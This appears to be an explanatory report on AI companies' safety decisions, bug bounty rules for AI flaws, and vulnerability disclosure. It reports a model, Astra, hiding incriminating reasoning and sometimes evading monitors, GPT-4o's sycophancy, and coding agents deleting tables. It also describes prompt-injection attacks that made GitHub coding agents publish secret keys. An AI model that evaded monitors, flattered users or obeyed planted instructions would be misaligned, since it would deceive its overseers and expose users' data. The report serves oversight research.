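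OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra had reached the threshold, because the test results made it plausible. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also voluntarily informed the White House, and that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

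More testing confirmed the concern. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an exercise with 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During the exercise, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another test, experts had Astra target a hardened browser. It built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a file.

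OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. It had never published a planned release date, so the delay could have been four weeks or only a few days. OpenAI had separately paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, which makes it harder to tell how much delay the threshold alone caused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards but gives no figure.

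The precautions also affected customers. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI warned everyone else that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but on the API the task would stop. The extra training made the model harder to misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

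A second warning didn't delay the release. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI argued that these results came from tests that asked for evasion, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often overall. That is a fair reason to release it, but monitoring was one of the protections OpenAI had added to make the release safe, and the framework has no threshold for how much harder a model's reasoning can become to monitor before the company has to stop.

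### Why flattery is harder to stop than hacking

Side by side, the decisions look like this.

| Case | Known beforehand | Who knew | Who decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The model "felt" off; users liked it | Some expert testers | Unnamed people at OpenAI | Rollback; new sycophancy tests |
| Grok, May 2025 | Similar incident in February | xAI | An employee who bypassed review | Published prompts; promised stricter review |
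| Grok, July 2025 | Grok's instructions had caused trouble before | Unclear | Unclear | Code removed; Grok 4 launched within days |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | It could exploit unknown flaws | Anthropic's testers | Unnamed people at Anthropic | About 50 partners got access; safeguarded version in June |
| Anthropic's engineers, April 2026 | Exposure was outgrowing defences | Security team | Security team directed the effort | About 150 engineers moved; most features paused |
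| Astra, August 2026 | Critical cyber capability was possible | Staff and expert assessors | Unnamed people at OpenAI | Delay, stronger safeguards and limited access |

The three cases of restraint all concerned computer security, where the possible harm was severe and engineers could demonstrate it. A working attack on a browser is very hard to dispute, whereas a tester who says that a model feels wrong has to persuade colleagues who have data showing that users like it.

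Thresholds set in advance were less common. Astra had one, but Mythos Preview had none that applied, and Anthropic's engineers had criteria for returning to product work but no published trigger for leaving it. Companies can also weaken thresholds they have already set. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, arguing that a developer who paused alone could leave the world less safe. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler said the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

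All three cases probably required support from senior executives, though this is mostly an inference from their scale. A security team can't take 150 engineers off product work unless the company's leaders agree. The companies that held back could also keep some of the benefit by selling to vetted partners or by releasing the model a little later with safeguards. None of these cases shows a company permanently giving up a valuable product.

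Flattery and emotional dependence don't fit this pattern well, mainly because they can improve a product team's metrics. Flattery might bring an ordinary user back the next day, while a model's skill at hacking wouldn't. In the GPT-4o launch, the product team could read an A/B result as success while Model Behavior read the same result as a sign of a problem. OpenAI already had some evidence of this problem from a month-long study of 981 people with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, but the finding was still a good reason not to treat frequent use as proof that the product was helping.

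Companies can measure these harms. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which at 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people. If an update doubled that rate, an A/B test with roughly 34,000 people in each group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, would have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. This assumes that the signs appeared during the test and that the company could recognise them reliably. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but nobody was searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

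OpenAI has acted on users' dependence on chatbots before, but in another company's product. In 2020, some of its staff became worried about Replika, an app built on OpenAI's technology whose users were falling in love with their chatbots. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm to users from chatbots designed to keep people engaged "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Cutting off one outside developer is a much smaller sacrifice than making ChatGPT less appealing, and by late 2025 OpenAI was planning to allow erotic conversations for adults in ChatGPT.

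OpenAI now has most of what it would need to treat sycophancy more like cyber risk: a test, a way to measure it in real traffic, and a written commitment to consider blocking a launch. It lacks a limit. In August 2026, OpenAI's staff knew roughly when they had to slow down from the definition of critical cyber capability, but the GPT-5 system card reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 without specifying what score would have been too high.

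## Which flaws do bug bounties pay for?

Staff who run a bug bounty have to decide whether each report earns money, so they need the kind of limit that OpenAI's sycophancy tests lack. Bug bounty rules are therefore a good guide to what a company counts as a defect. The large AI companies mostly pay for flaws that let an attacker use a product to harm someone else. When a user gets a model to break its own rules, the companies usually pay only in a separate, closed contest.

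### From report to payment

Suppose a researcher finds that a planted web page can make Microsoft's Copilot leak part of another user's chat history. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer versions of the assistant. The researcher submits the attack through an online portal, with steps to reproduce it and the ID of the conversation in which it worked. Microsoft pays only if the attack works on the latest version of the product.

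The reward then depends on both the severity of the flaw and the quality of the report. If Microsoft classes the leak as critical information disclosure, it pays $12,000 for a high-quality report and $4,000 for a low-quality one. It pays nothing for a low-severity leak, whatever the quality of the report. Paying more for a good report makes sense because a clear one can save engineers days of work.

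Somebody also has to work out which team or company can fix the flaw. Microsoft asks researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, but a person using Copilot often can't tell whether the model or Microsoft's own code is at fault. OpenAI can also transfer a report between its safety and security bounty teams.

Apple gives the clearest account of what happens after a researcher submits a report. Its website acknowledges the report automatically, then shows the researcher when Apple has reviewed it, judged its impact and fixed the flaw. Apple resolves most reports within 90 days and normally decides on the reward only after the fix. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. Both companies pay only for the first usable report of a flaw, and payment doesn't determine whether customers are told about the flaw.

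Researchers can also earn nothing for a working attack because the company already knows about the problem. In its May 2026 rules, Anthropic warned that it was working on a broader fix for ways around the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, and would probably close new reports as duplicates. Microsoft similarly excludes kinds of flaws that it is already trying to fix more broadly. These rules keep a company from paying many people for the same problem, but they also give researchers less reason to look for worse versions of it before it is fixed.

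### What four companies count as a defect

| Programme | Pays for | Doesn't pay for | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Planted text that hijacks an agent at least 50% of the time; other serious harm by agents; ways to evade bans | Jailbreaks | $250 minimum |
| Google, AI programme | Attacks that change a victim's account, leak private data or steal a model | Jailbreaks; alignment issues | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
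| Anthropic, security bounty (May 2026) | Flaws in code and infrastructure | Model content, including jailbreaks and hallucinations | $100 if a report leads only to a documentation change |
| Microsoft, Copilot bounty | Security flaws of at least moderate severity | Harmful content; prompt injection that affects only the attacker | $250 to $30,000 |

Google and Microsoft both in effect pay for harm to a victim, largely regardless of the technique used. According to SecurityWeek, Google excludes prompt injection by name, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues. But it pays its highest base reward, $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gemini, and a planted instruction is an obvious way to do that. Microsoft pays for a prompt injection only if it affects the security of someone other than the attacker.

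Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* reports that Google pays at most $5,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker steal a model, a quarter of the base reward for a flaw that lets an attacker tamper with one person's account. That looks much too low, because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any of the production safeguards.

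A company can decide that a risk isn't a defect, as Anthropic does in its rules. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic considers this risk the responsibility of the user who turns the mode on. If a report leads the company to describe a security risk in its documentation, the researcher may get $100. That can be fair, because a coding agent that can't change files isn't much use. But documenting a risk also costs far less than redesigning the product, and Anthropic decides which to do.

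OpenAI will consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". GPT-4o's flattery would have been hard to fit under this rule, because OpenAI had no single fault to repair.

AI flaws still account for a small share of bug bounty payments. Google had paid just over $430,000 for them by the time it launched its AI programme in 2025. That year it paid more than $17 million to over 700 researchers across all its programmes, according to its annual review. An invitation-only hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 AI reports and over $400,000 in rewards. If the $430,000 includes that event, Google had paid no more than about $30,000 for AI flaws through ordinary submissions.

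### An attack that works 40% of the time

OpenAI's 50% rule applies to planted text that takes over a user's agent. The email about a restructuring, which worked on ChatGPT 50% of the time, would have only just qualified. An attack that works 40% of the time would not, even though an attacker can simply try again. Each try fails with a probability of 0.6, so the chance that at least one of five independent tries succeeds is

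1 − 0.6⁵ = 1 − 0.078 ≈ 92%.

Five tries against the same person may not be independent. If the first fails because of how that person uses the assistant, the others may fail for the same reason. But an attacker can also send one email each to 5,000 people. If the attack works on 40% of them on average, it will succeed against about 2,000 people, whether or not the tries are independent.

A company does need some rule of this kind, because without one a researcher could run an attack a thousand times and send in the one success. Staff also need more tries to verify a fix when the attack works less often. An engineer needs five tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success if the flaw is still there and the attack works half the time, six if it works 40% of the time, and 59 if it works 5% of the time. This extra testing could justify a cut-off of a few per cent, but not 50%, because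 a 40% attack takes only one more try to check than a 50% attack.

The threshold is also imprecise in practice. If staff try an attack ten times and require five successes, an attack with a 40% success rate has about a 37% chance of passing, and one with a 60% success rate has about a 17% chance of failing. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of tries.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% threshold "far too high" and suggests that a single success might be enough. For minor harms, that would leave staff spending much of their time on flukes. A better rule would weigh the success rate against the damage, since a 5% chance of sending someone's tax records to a stranger is worse than a 60% chance of revealing a lunch appointment. OpenAI's fuller programme rules, as the post quotes them, already do this to some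 extent by accepting "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the result is serious and the researcher can show that it wasn't a fluke. It is unclear how staff reconcile this with the 50% threshold in the announcement.

According to the same post, the programme had rewarded only six reports at the time of writing, and the average payment over the previous three months was the $250 minimum. Its author thinks the most likely reason is that OpenAI's products were already fairly robust. A strict threshold for rewards, or too few people looking, would produce the same numbers, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what OpenAI rejected.

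### What 264 companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a USENIX Security paper by Piao, Li and Woods (2025), provides the best evidence on the wider industry. The researchers narrowed lists of AI products from the research company Gartner to 264 companies. They looked for a way to report flaws to each company, using bounty platforms, search engines, the company's website and "security.txt" files, which list a website's security contacts. They found 168 policies. Two of the researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages about AI by theme and largely agreed. The team then coded every passage about AI.

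Of the companies studied, 96, or 36%, had no reporting channel that the researchers could find. Another 40% ran bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that make their own models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8% lacked a channel.

Piao and colleagues report that jailbreaks are accepted by 27% of the policies that take a position on them, or three of 11. The last column here divides the paper's counts by all 264 companies instead.

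| Flaw | Accept | Exclude | Share of policies that take a position | Share of all 264 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% | 3.4% |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 | 90% | 3.4% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% | 3.8% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% | 3.8% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% | 1.1% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% | 0.4% |

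Neither percentage gives the share of companies that would accept a report. The first leaves out every company whose policy doesn't mention the flaw, and the second counts those companies as refusing, which is often wrong. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no AI rules in its policy but still patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code on a user's computer. The counts are also so small that the acceptance rate for jailbreaks would rise from 27% to 45% if two of the eight companies that exclude them began accepting them.

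The ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages because it matches the large companies' rules. Companies accept a flaw much more readily when they can describe it as a breach of ordinary security, such as one customer reading another's data, than when the problem is the content of the model's output.

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the entries, but only 5% of the companies accept such problems as reportable flaws. The 41% probably overstates how common these problems are, because the database relies heavily on the press, which is more likely to cover an offensive chatbot than a quietly patched leak. The researchers don't ask companies to pay for reports of these problems, but they recommend at least tracking them through dedicated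 reporting channels and usage monitoring, which is closer to the work of a trust and safety team.

The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and some have since changed. Piao and colleagues listed OpenAI among the companies that send reports of AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel. OpenAI has since started paying for reports of agent hijacking through its safety bounty, which still excludes jailbreaks.

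### Should companies pay for jailbreaks?

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, in contests with vetted entrants. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all five questions on biological safety. The prompt had to work from a fresh chat in the desktop version of Codex without triggering moderation. OpenAI took applications from April to June and required entrants to keep their prompts and findings secret. By July, the company's private biology bounty was offering up to $50,000, according to Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026).

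Anthropic's maximum prize has also grown, according to the forum post, from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and $35,000 in the programme running when the post was written. Higher prizes could mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or that the companies now consider them more dangerous.

One reason to exclude jailbreaks outside these contests is that a user can reword a successful prompt endlessly. A company that paid $250 per prompt could spend $250,000 on a thousand versions of one weakness. Another reason is that engineers have no single fault to fix. In a former policy quoted by Piao and colleagues, OpenAI told researchers that problems with a model's safety were "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google's reasons, also quoted in the paper, are that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks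 may be impossible.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also distinguish security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix, from abuse risks. An abuse risk often comes with a useful feature, so the company should keep the feature and stop people from exploiting it at scale. On this view, companies should handle jailbreaks mostly through monitoring and account bans, and paying for individual examples doesn't help much.

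The lack of a complete fix is the weakest of these reasons, because it applies equally to prompt injection. OpenAI doesn't expect to solve prompt injection fully, yet it pays for examples because each one can help it make attacks harder. Examples of jailbreaks can help in the same way. Anthropic, for instance, trained a classifier to block the jailbreak that had led to export controls on Fable 5. Companies rarely rely on this argument. Piao and colleagues counted the reasons companies gave for excluding AI flaws of any kind. Eight cited too little demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and only two said they couldn't patch the problem.

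The endless variants of a jailbreak are a more serious problem, but a company could pay once for each underlying weakness, as Anthropic already does for ordinary flaws. It would be harder to tell whether two jailbreaks share a weakness than whether two bugs do, because staff can't point to a faulty line of code. They could still test whether a defence against one jailbreak also stops the other.

Google's point about the user's own session holds when someone coaxes a chatbot into swearing, but not when the answer helps the user hurt other people. The forum post argues that companies should pay at least for jailbreaks that give substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks, since a terrorist group would need to succeed only once.

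A fully open bounty would also be most dangerous for such jailbreaks, because it would invite thousands of strangers to try to extract information about weapons, and experts would have to check whether the answers were accurate. Closed contests are a sensible compromise. The fixed questions give staff a clear test of success, and requiring a single prompt to work on all of them screens out most trivial variants.

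However, the contests leave out everyday harms. A prompt that reliably gets an assistant to write convincing scam emails is too harmful to ignore, but it falls outside the biology contests, and the open programmes exclude jailbreaks. The finder can email it to Anthropic, use the reporting button in a Google product or file it on Microsoft's portal as "AI derived harm", but normally isn't paid. Many people instead post their jailbreaks on social media, where scammers can read them. A small reward for each new general technique seems worth trying for these harms, but companies have had good reason in 2026 to be wary of opening new programmes to the public.

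### The flood of AI-written reports

Bug bounties rely on plausible reports taking skill and effort to write, and AI has removed most of the effort. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a bounty platform whose clients include OpenAI, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false positives or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had already suspended their bounty in January, and the software company Nextcloud paused its own in April.

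HackerOne, another platform, has received more high-quality AI-assisted reports, and its chief executive warned against dismissing such reports outright. Ross McKerchar, head of information security at the security company Sophos, said that even experienced researchers were "sometimes getting led on by the agents". So a company can't safely sort reports by who sent them or by whether AI helped.

Microsoft kept paying bounties, giving out more than $20 million in the year to June 2026 for 2,531 eligible reports from 562 researchers. A year earlier it gave $17 million to 344 researchers (eSecurity Planet, *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*, 2026). Average earnings per researcher fell from $49,000 to about $35,000. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft credited AI for part of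 the increase, but had also begun rewarding flaws in software that its earlier bounties didn't cover. The two years are therefore not directly comparable, and the totals don't show how many bad reports Microsoft's staff had to read.

In June, Apple instead capped the number of new reports a researcher can have open and added a 30-day cooling-off period, though researchers can ask for a higher limit. Bynario, a seven-person security start-up, hit the limit while it had a serious macOS flaw to report. 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* says Bynario had already filed five bugs that year, while The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* cites the company's own figure of 50 in three weeks. Apple contacted Bynario after press coverage and, according to The Next Web, patched the flaw. A cap is a crude filter because it restricts productive researchers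 as much as careless ones.

Apple also has a better filter for some kinds of flaw, called "Target Flags". These are markers that a researcher can capture only by getting past a protection. A captured flag is much harder to fake than a written explanation. If someone keeps sending unchecked AI findings, Apple may stop processing their reports for 180 days, but it still accepts reports that include a captured flag.

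Google cut the base reward for memory errors in Chrome to $500, and some rewards are now a tenth of what they were, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. It raised the top reward for the hardest attack on its Pixel phones from $1 million to $1.5 million. Google now prefers a short demonstration that a bug exists to a long report, because its own tools can explain the bug and suggest a fix. This pricing is reasonable because Google has less need to pay outsiders for routine discoveries. Its internal agents have found more than 500 flaws of one common type in its web applications.

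Changing the rewards did not solve the problem of invalid AI reports in Google's open-source bounty programme. In March, the company complained of AI reports that contained made-up ways to trigger a flaw or described real errors in code that never runs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). It demanded stronger proof and stopped rewarding some minor flaws. On 1 October, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the programme because the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. Google still accepts reports about the software supply chain (Keverenge, 2026), which were also part of the programme's original scope (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It promised an update in early 2027.

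The pause didn't cover Google's AI programme, but a similar flood of reports would be harder to manage there. An engineer can often confirm a memory error by running a short program and watching the browser crash. Staff checking whether an email can hijack an assistant have to run the attack repeatedly and judge how much harm it could do. Anthropic already requires a working proof of concept and may close unverified AI-written reports without further review. OpenAI's 50% rule probably also serves partly as a filter, but it excludes some dangerous attacks as well as flukes.

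In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top bounty to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). It also announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's systems alongside its own staff. Like Google's new prices, these changes favour specialists who can find the most serious flaws, but they do little for an ordinary user who notices that an assistant can be persuaded to help a scammer.

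## What do companies disclose about flaws in their AI products?

When a company pays a bounty, it settles the report with the person who found the flaw, but it may tell nobody else, including customers still running the faulty version. Companies decide separately what to tell other people, and they make four distinct kinds of disclosure.

When a company discloses a flaw in its own product, it mostly helps its customers, who can update, change a setting or check whether anyone has already used the flaw against them. This is probably the most painful kind of disclosure for the company, because it has to admit a mistake to paying customers and gives attackers a hint. Reporting a flaw in another company's software helps that company's users, and it takes staff time but doesn't harm the finder's reputation.

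Reports on misuse mainly help investigators elsewhere who may be facing the same criminals. Anthropic's *Security* news page lists one from September 2026, with case studies of malicious operations that the company's Threat Intelligence team had disrupted over eight months. Such a report can teach criminals how a company catches them, but the company has a good reason to publish it because the wrongdoers are outsiders and catching them makes the company look vigilant. Notifying a government lets officials respond to an emergency or spot a pattern across companies. These notifications usually stay confidential, though they can lead to an investigation. Some are voluntary, as when OpenAI told the White House about Astra.

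Based on these drawbacks alone, we would expect companies to be more willing to disclose their users' crimes and other companies' flaws than their own flaws. But most of their own flaws don't need a public warning. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), and customers don't use those systems, so a notice about each issue would be of little use to them. Deciding whether to disclose a flaw is harder when it is in a product that customers run themselves.

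### Three agents on GitHub

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Many projects let strangers propose changes or report problems, and some use an AI agent to read these messages automatically. The agent often has access to the project's secret keys. Anyone who has these keys can run up bills on a paid service or, in some cases, alter the code.

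The security researcher Aonan Guan found that a stranger could plant instructions in such a message and make the agent publish the keys on GitHub, where the attacker could collect them. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot Agent. With the first two, an attacker only had to post the message, because the agent started automatically. With Copilot, someone on the project had to assign the problem to the agent, but that person couldn't see the planted instructions.

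All three companies confirmed the problem and paid bounties. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports $100 from Anthropic, $500 from GitHub and an undisclosed amount from Google. Guan's own account, available in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), puts Google's payment at $1,337, as does SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Guan and his colleagues received the payment, so that figure is almost certainly right, and the three payments total $1,937.

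Anthropic received a report of the flaw in October 2025. It asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens, confirmed that it could, and raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, which counts as critical. In November it paid a $100 bounty. Anthropic's May 2026 bounty rules set a $100 payment for documentation changes. If that rule already applied in November 2025, it would explain the small payment for a critical flaw.

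According to Guan, Anthropic told him that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The company blocked one command the attack had used and added security advice to the documentation. Google added instructions to the agent's system prompt but didn't change the agent's tools. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's product should still work in principle with different wording, although he hadn't attempted a full bypass of the fix.

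GitHub first closed Guan's report, saying that the problem was a known issue without significant security risk and that its staff couldn't reproduce it. Guan replied with evidence from the product's code that GitHub had built protections against exactly this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid him in March 2026. It called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict the agent further.

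The Next Web reports that none of the three companies issued a CVE or published an advisory (a security notice to customers). This matters most for the Anthropic and Google tools, because each project chooses which version to run and can stay on an old one indefinitely. Without a CVE, scanning tools couldn't flag the old versions. Maintainers would have had to notice a change in the documentation or read Guan's post in April 2026, about six months after his report to Anthropic.

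It is unclear how many projects were exposed. By default, GitHub withholds secret keys when a stranger proposes a change from a separate copy of the code, but some projects override this. The Next Web writes of vulnerabilities "already being exploited in the wild" but describes no real attack on these three products.

Even without a complete fix, maintainers could have protected themselves by taking away the agent's keys or limiting its tools, if someone had told them that the danger was critical and not just theoretical. The companies could defend their silence on the grounds that an advisory normally tells customers which version is safe, and no version of these agents is fully safe from prompt injection. They could also argue that a warning without a complete fix might help attackers more than customers.

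The companies also publish identifiers for other flaws in coding agents. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) mentions an earlier flaw in how Claude Code asks for confirmation, which received a CVE and a patch. On 24 April 2026, nine days after Guan's post, Google published an advisory for a different critical flaw in Gemini CLI and its GitHub tool (OSV, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, 2026). The CVE followed two months later. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists Gemini CLI versions before 0.39.1 and GitHub tool versions before 0.1.22 as vulnerable (*CVE-2026-12537*, 2026). Maintainers can quickly check whether they use one of these versions, but nobody gave them comparable information for Guan's attack.

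### When does a CVE help?

The CVE Program authorises many organisations, including some software companies, to issue CVE identifiers. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), the issuer typically reserves an identifier when it accepts a report or confirms the flaw. It publishes the record once the flaw is public, usually together with a fix. If a vendor isn't an issuer or doesn't respond, a researcher can get an identifier from an independent issuer and publish without the vendor's cooperation. It is less clear that a researcher can do this when the vendor has responded and paid, as all three vendors had in Guan's case.

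Under the program's rules at the time, issuers could not refuse an identifier solely because a product ran in the cloud or used AI. Issuers were also told they "should" assign one if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if someone other than the issuer had to act or assess the risk. Guan's findings seem to meet both conditions, but "should" leaves room for judgement, so the companies didn't clearly break a rule.

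Microsoft disclosed EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that let an attacker steal a company's data by sending one email, after fixing it. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. On 11 June, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 and Aim Security described its research. Customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that it was publishing the notice only for transparency, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*.

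EchoLeak got a CVE even though customers could do nothing about it, while the flaws that some customers needed to act on did not. Microsoft was following its June 2024 policy of issuing CVEs for cloud flaws even when customers don't have to do anything (*Toward greater transparency*, 2024). EchoLeak's public record in the GCVE database has the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which means customers shouldn't look for an update. Microsoft has continued the practice, for instance with another Copilot leak (*CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*). Google Cloud has a similar policy for critical flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. Neither policy led to a CVE for Guan's attacks, even though Microsoft owns GitHub.

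A CVE is much more useful when the customer has to install an update. When the vendor makes the fix entirely on its own servers, the CVE is mainly useful as a record. A bank, for example, can learn from it that an outsider could have read its files through Copilot for some months, and can then search its logs or give Copilot access to fewer files. A direct message to customers would inform the bank about as well. The public can also work out from EchoLeak's CVE that Microsoft took from January to May, or between 90 and 150 days, to fix a critical flaw, which the company might not have volunteered.

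GitHub's Copilot Agent falls between these cases. GitHub runs it as a service, so customers can't stay on an old version by mistake, but a warning could still have prompted them to check whether anyone had assigned the agent a message with hidden instructions.

Some risks don't suit CVEs. Salomon and colleagues, who work at Bluebear Security, describe three developers who had turned off approval requests from coding agents with access to a live database. Two of the agents deleted tables, but these were temporary ones that the developers meant to rebuild, so no production data was lost. The danger came from combining a permissive setting with powerful access, not from a software flaw that an update could fix. On another task, the agents could have deleted something important.

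Salomon and colleagues propose that a customer's security team keep an open record of each such arrangement until someone narrows the agent's access, adds a check or formally accepts the risk. The distinction is sound, although the example is an anonymised anecdote and a security company has an interest in persuading customers to track more kinds of risk. The distinction partly applies to Guan's attacks, because the danger depends on which keys and tools a project gives its agent. But Anthropic and Google also supplied the tools and changed them in response to his reports, so they had a change to announce.

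### The deadlines Anthropic sets for others

AI companies now find many flaws in other people's software, and *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies for reporting them. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives the software's maintainers a deadline, after which Anthropic intends to publish the flaw even if they have not fixed it. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would shorten the deadlines for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Its bounty rules set no comparable deadline for Anthropic itself.

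| | Flaws Anthropic finds, until the end of 2026 | Flaws Anthropic finds, from January 2027 | Flaws researchers find in Anthropic's products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before disclosure | 90 days | 30 days if critical or high severity, otherwise 45 | No fixed limit |
| If attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days | No separate limit |
| If nobody replies | Outside coordinator after 30 days | Outside coordinator after 15 days | No stated procedure |
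| Full technical details | 45 days after a patch | 30 days after a patch | After Anthropic's written confirmation |

Suppose Anthropic reports a critical flaw to a maintainer on 4 January 2027. The maintainer has until 3 February to fix it, or until 17 February if a fix is on the way and Anthropic grants a 14-day extension. If a patch comes out on 20 January, Anthropic can announce the flaw then, but would normally hold back the full technical details until 19 February to give users time to install the patch.

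A researcher who finds a critical flaw in Claude Code on the same day gets no such date. Anthropic writes that it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to tell anyone else that a flaw even exists until they have written confirmation from the company. In return, it promises to evaluate reports promptly and fix flaws "to the extent feasible". The rules also refer researchers to the general guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the bounty. A researcher who publishes without permission risks losing the reward and Anthropic's promise not to sue. If Guan had been able to hold Anthropic to its own 90-day limit, he could have published by the end of January 2026 instead of in April.

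There are some good reasons for the difference. Publishing a flaw in Claude too early could expose millions of people's conversations, and a company can't promise to fix every flaw within a month. But open-source maintainers can't promise that either, and many of them are volunteers.

Anthropic's argument for the new deadlines also weakens the case for open-ended silence about its own products. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old norms assumed people would write fixes at human speed and nobody else was likely to find the same bug soon. Models can now help with the fixes, and a bug found with one model is increasingly likely to be found with another. If so, keeping quiet about a flaw in Claude Code protects its users for less time than before, and Anthropic has better tools than most maintainers for fixing it quickly.

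The shorter deadlines will be hard on maintainers. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by late November and could confirm patches for 629, or about one in eight. Some of the rest may be recent or minor, but Anthropic admits that some serious flaws had been neither patched nor published by its 90-day deadline, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days. It also tries to make the policy easier on maintainers. A human researcher generally confirms each finding before Anthropic sends it, staff include a suggested patch where they can, and they agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a project a large batch.

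*FLARE-AI* (2026) points out that coordination gets harder when a flaw affects several companies at once. Such flaws are common in AI because one attack often works on many models. If Guan had published as soon as Anthropic changed its product, he would have shown attackers how to approach Google's and GitHub's. For flaws that affect many projects, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the information and support they need before the finding becomes public. Only Guan had that job for the three GitHub agents. Anthropic has since given disclosure more senior attention by hiring Lindsey Cerkovnik as its head of vulnerability disclosure and security community.

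### What the law makes companies report

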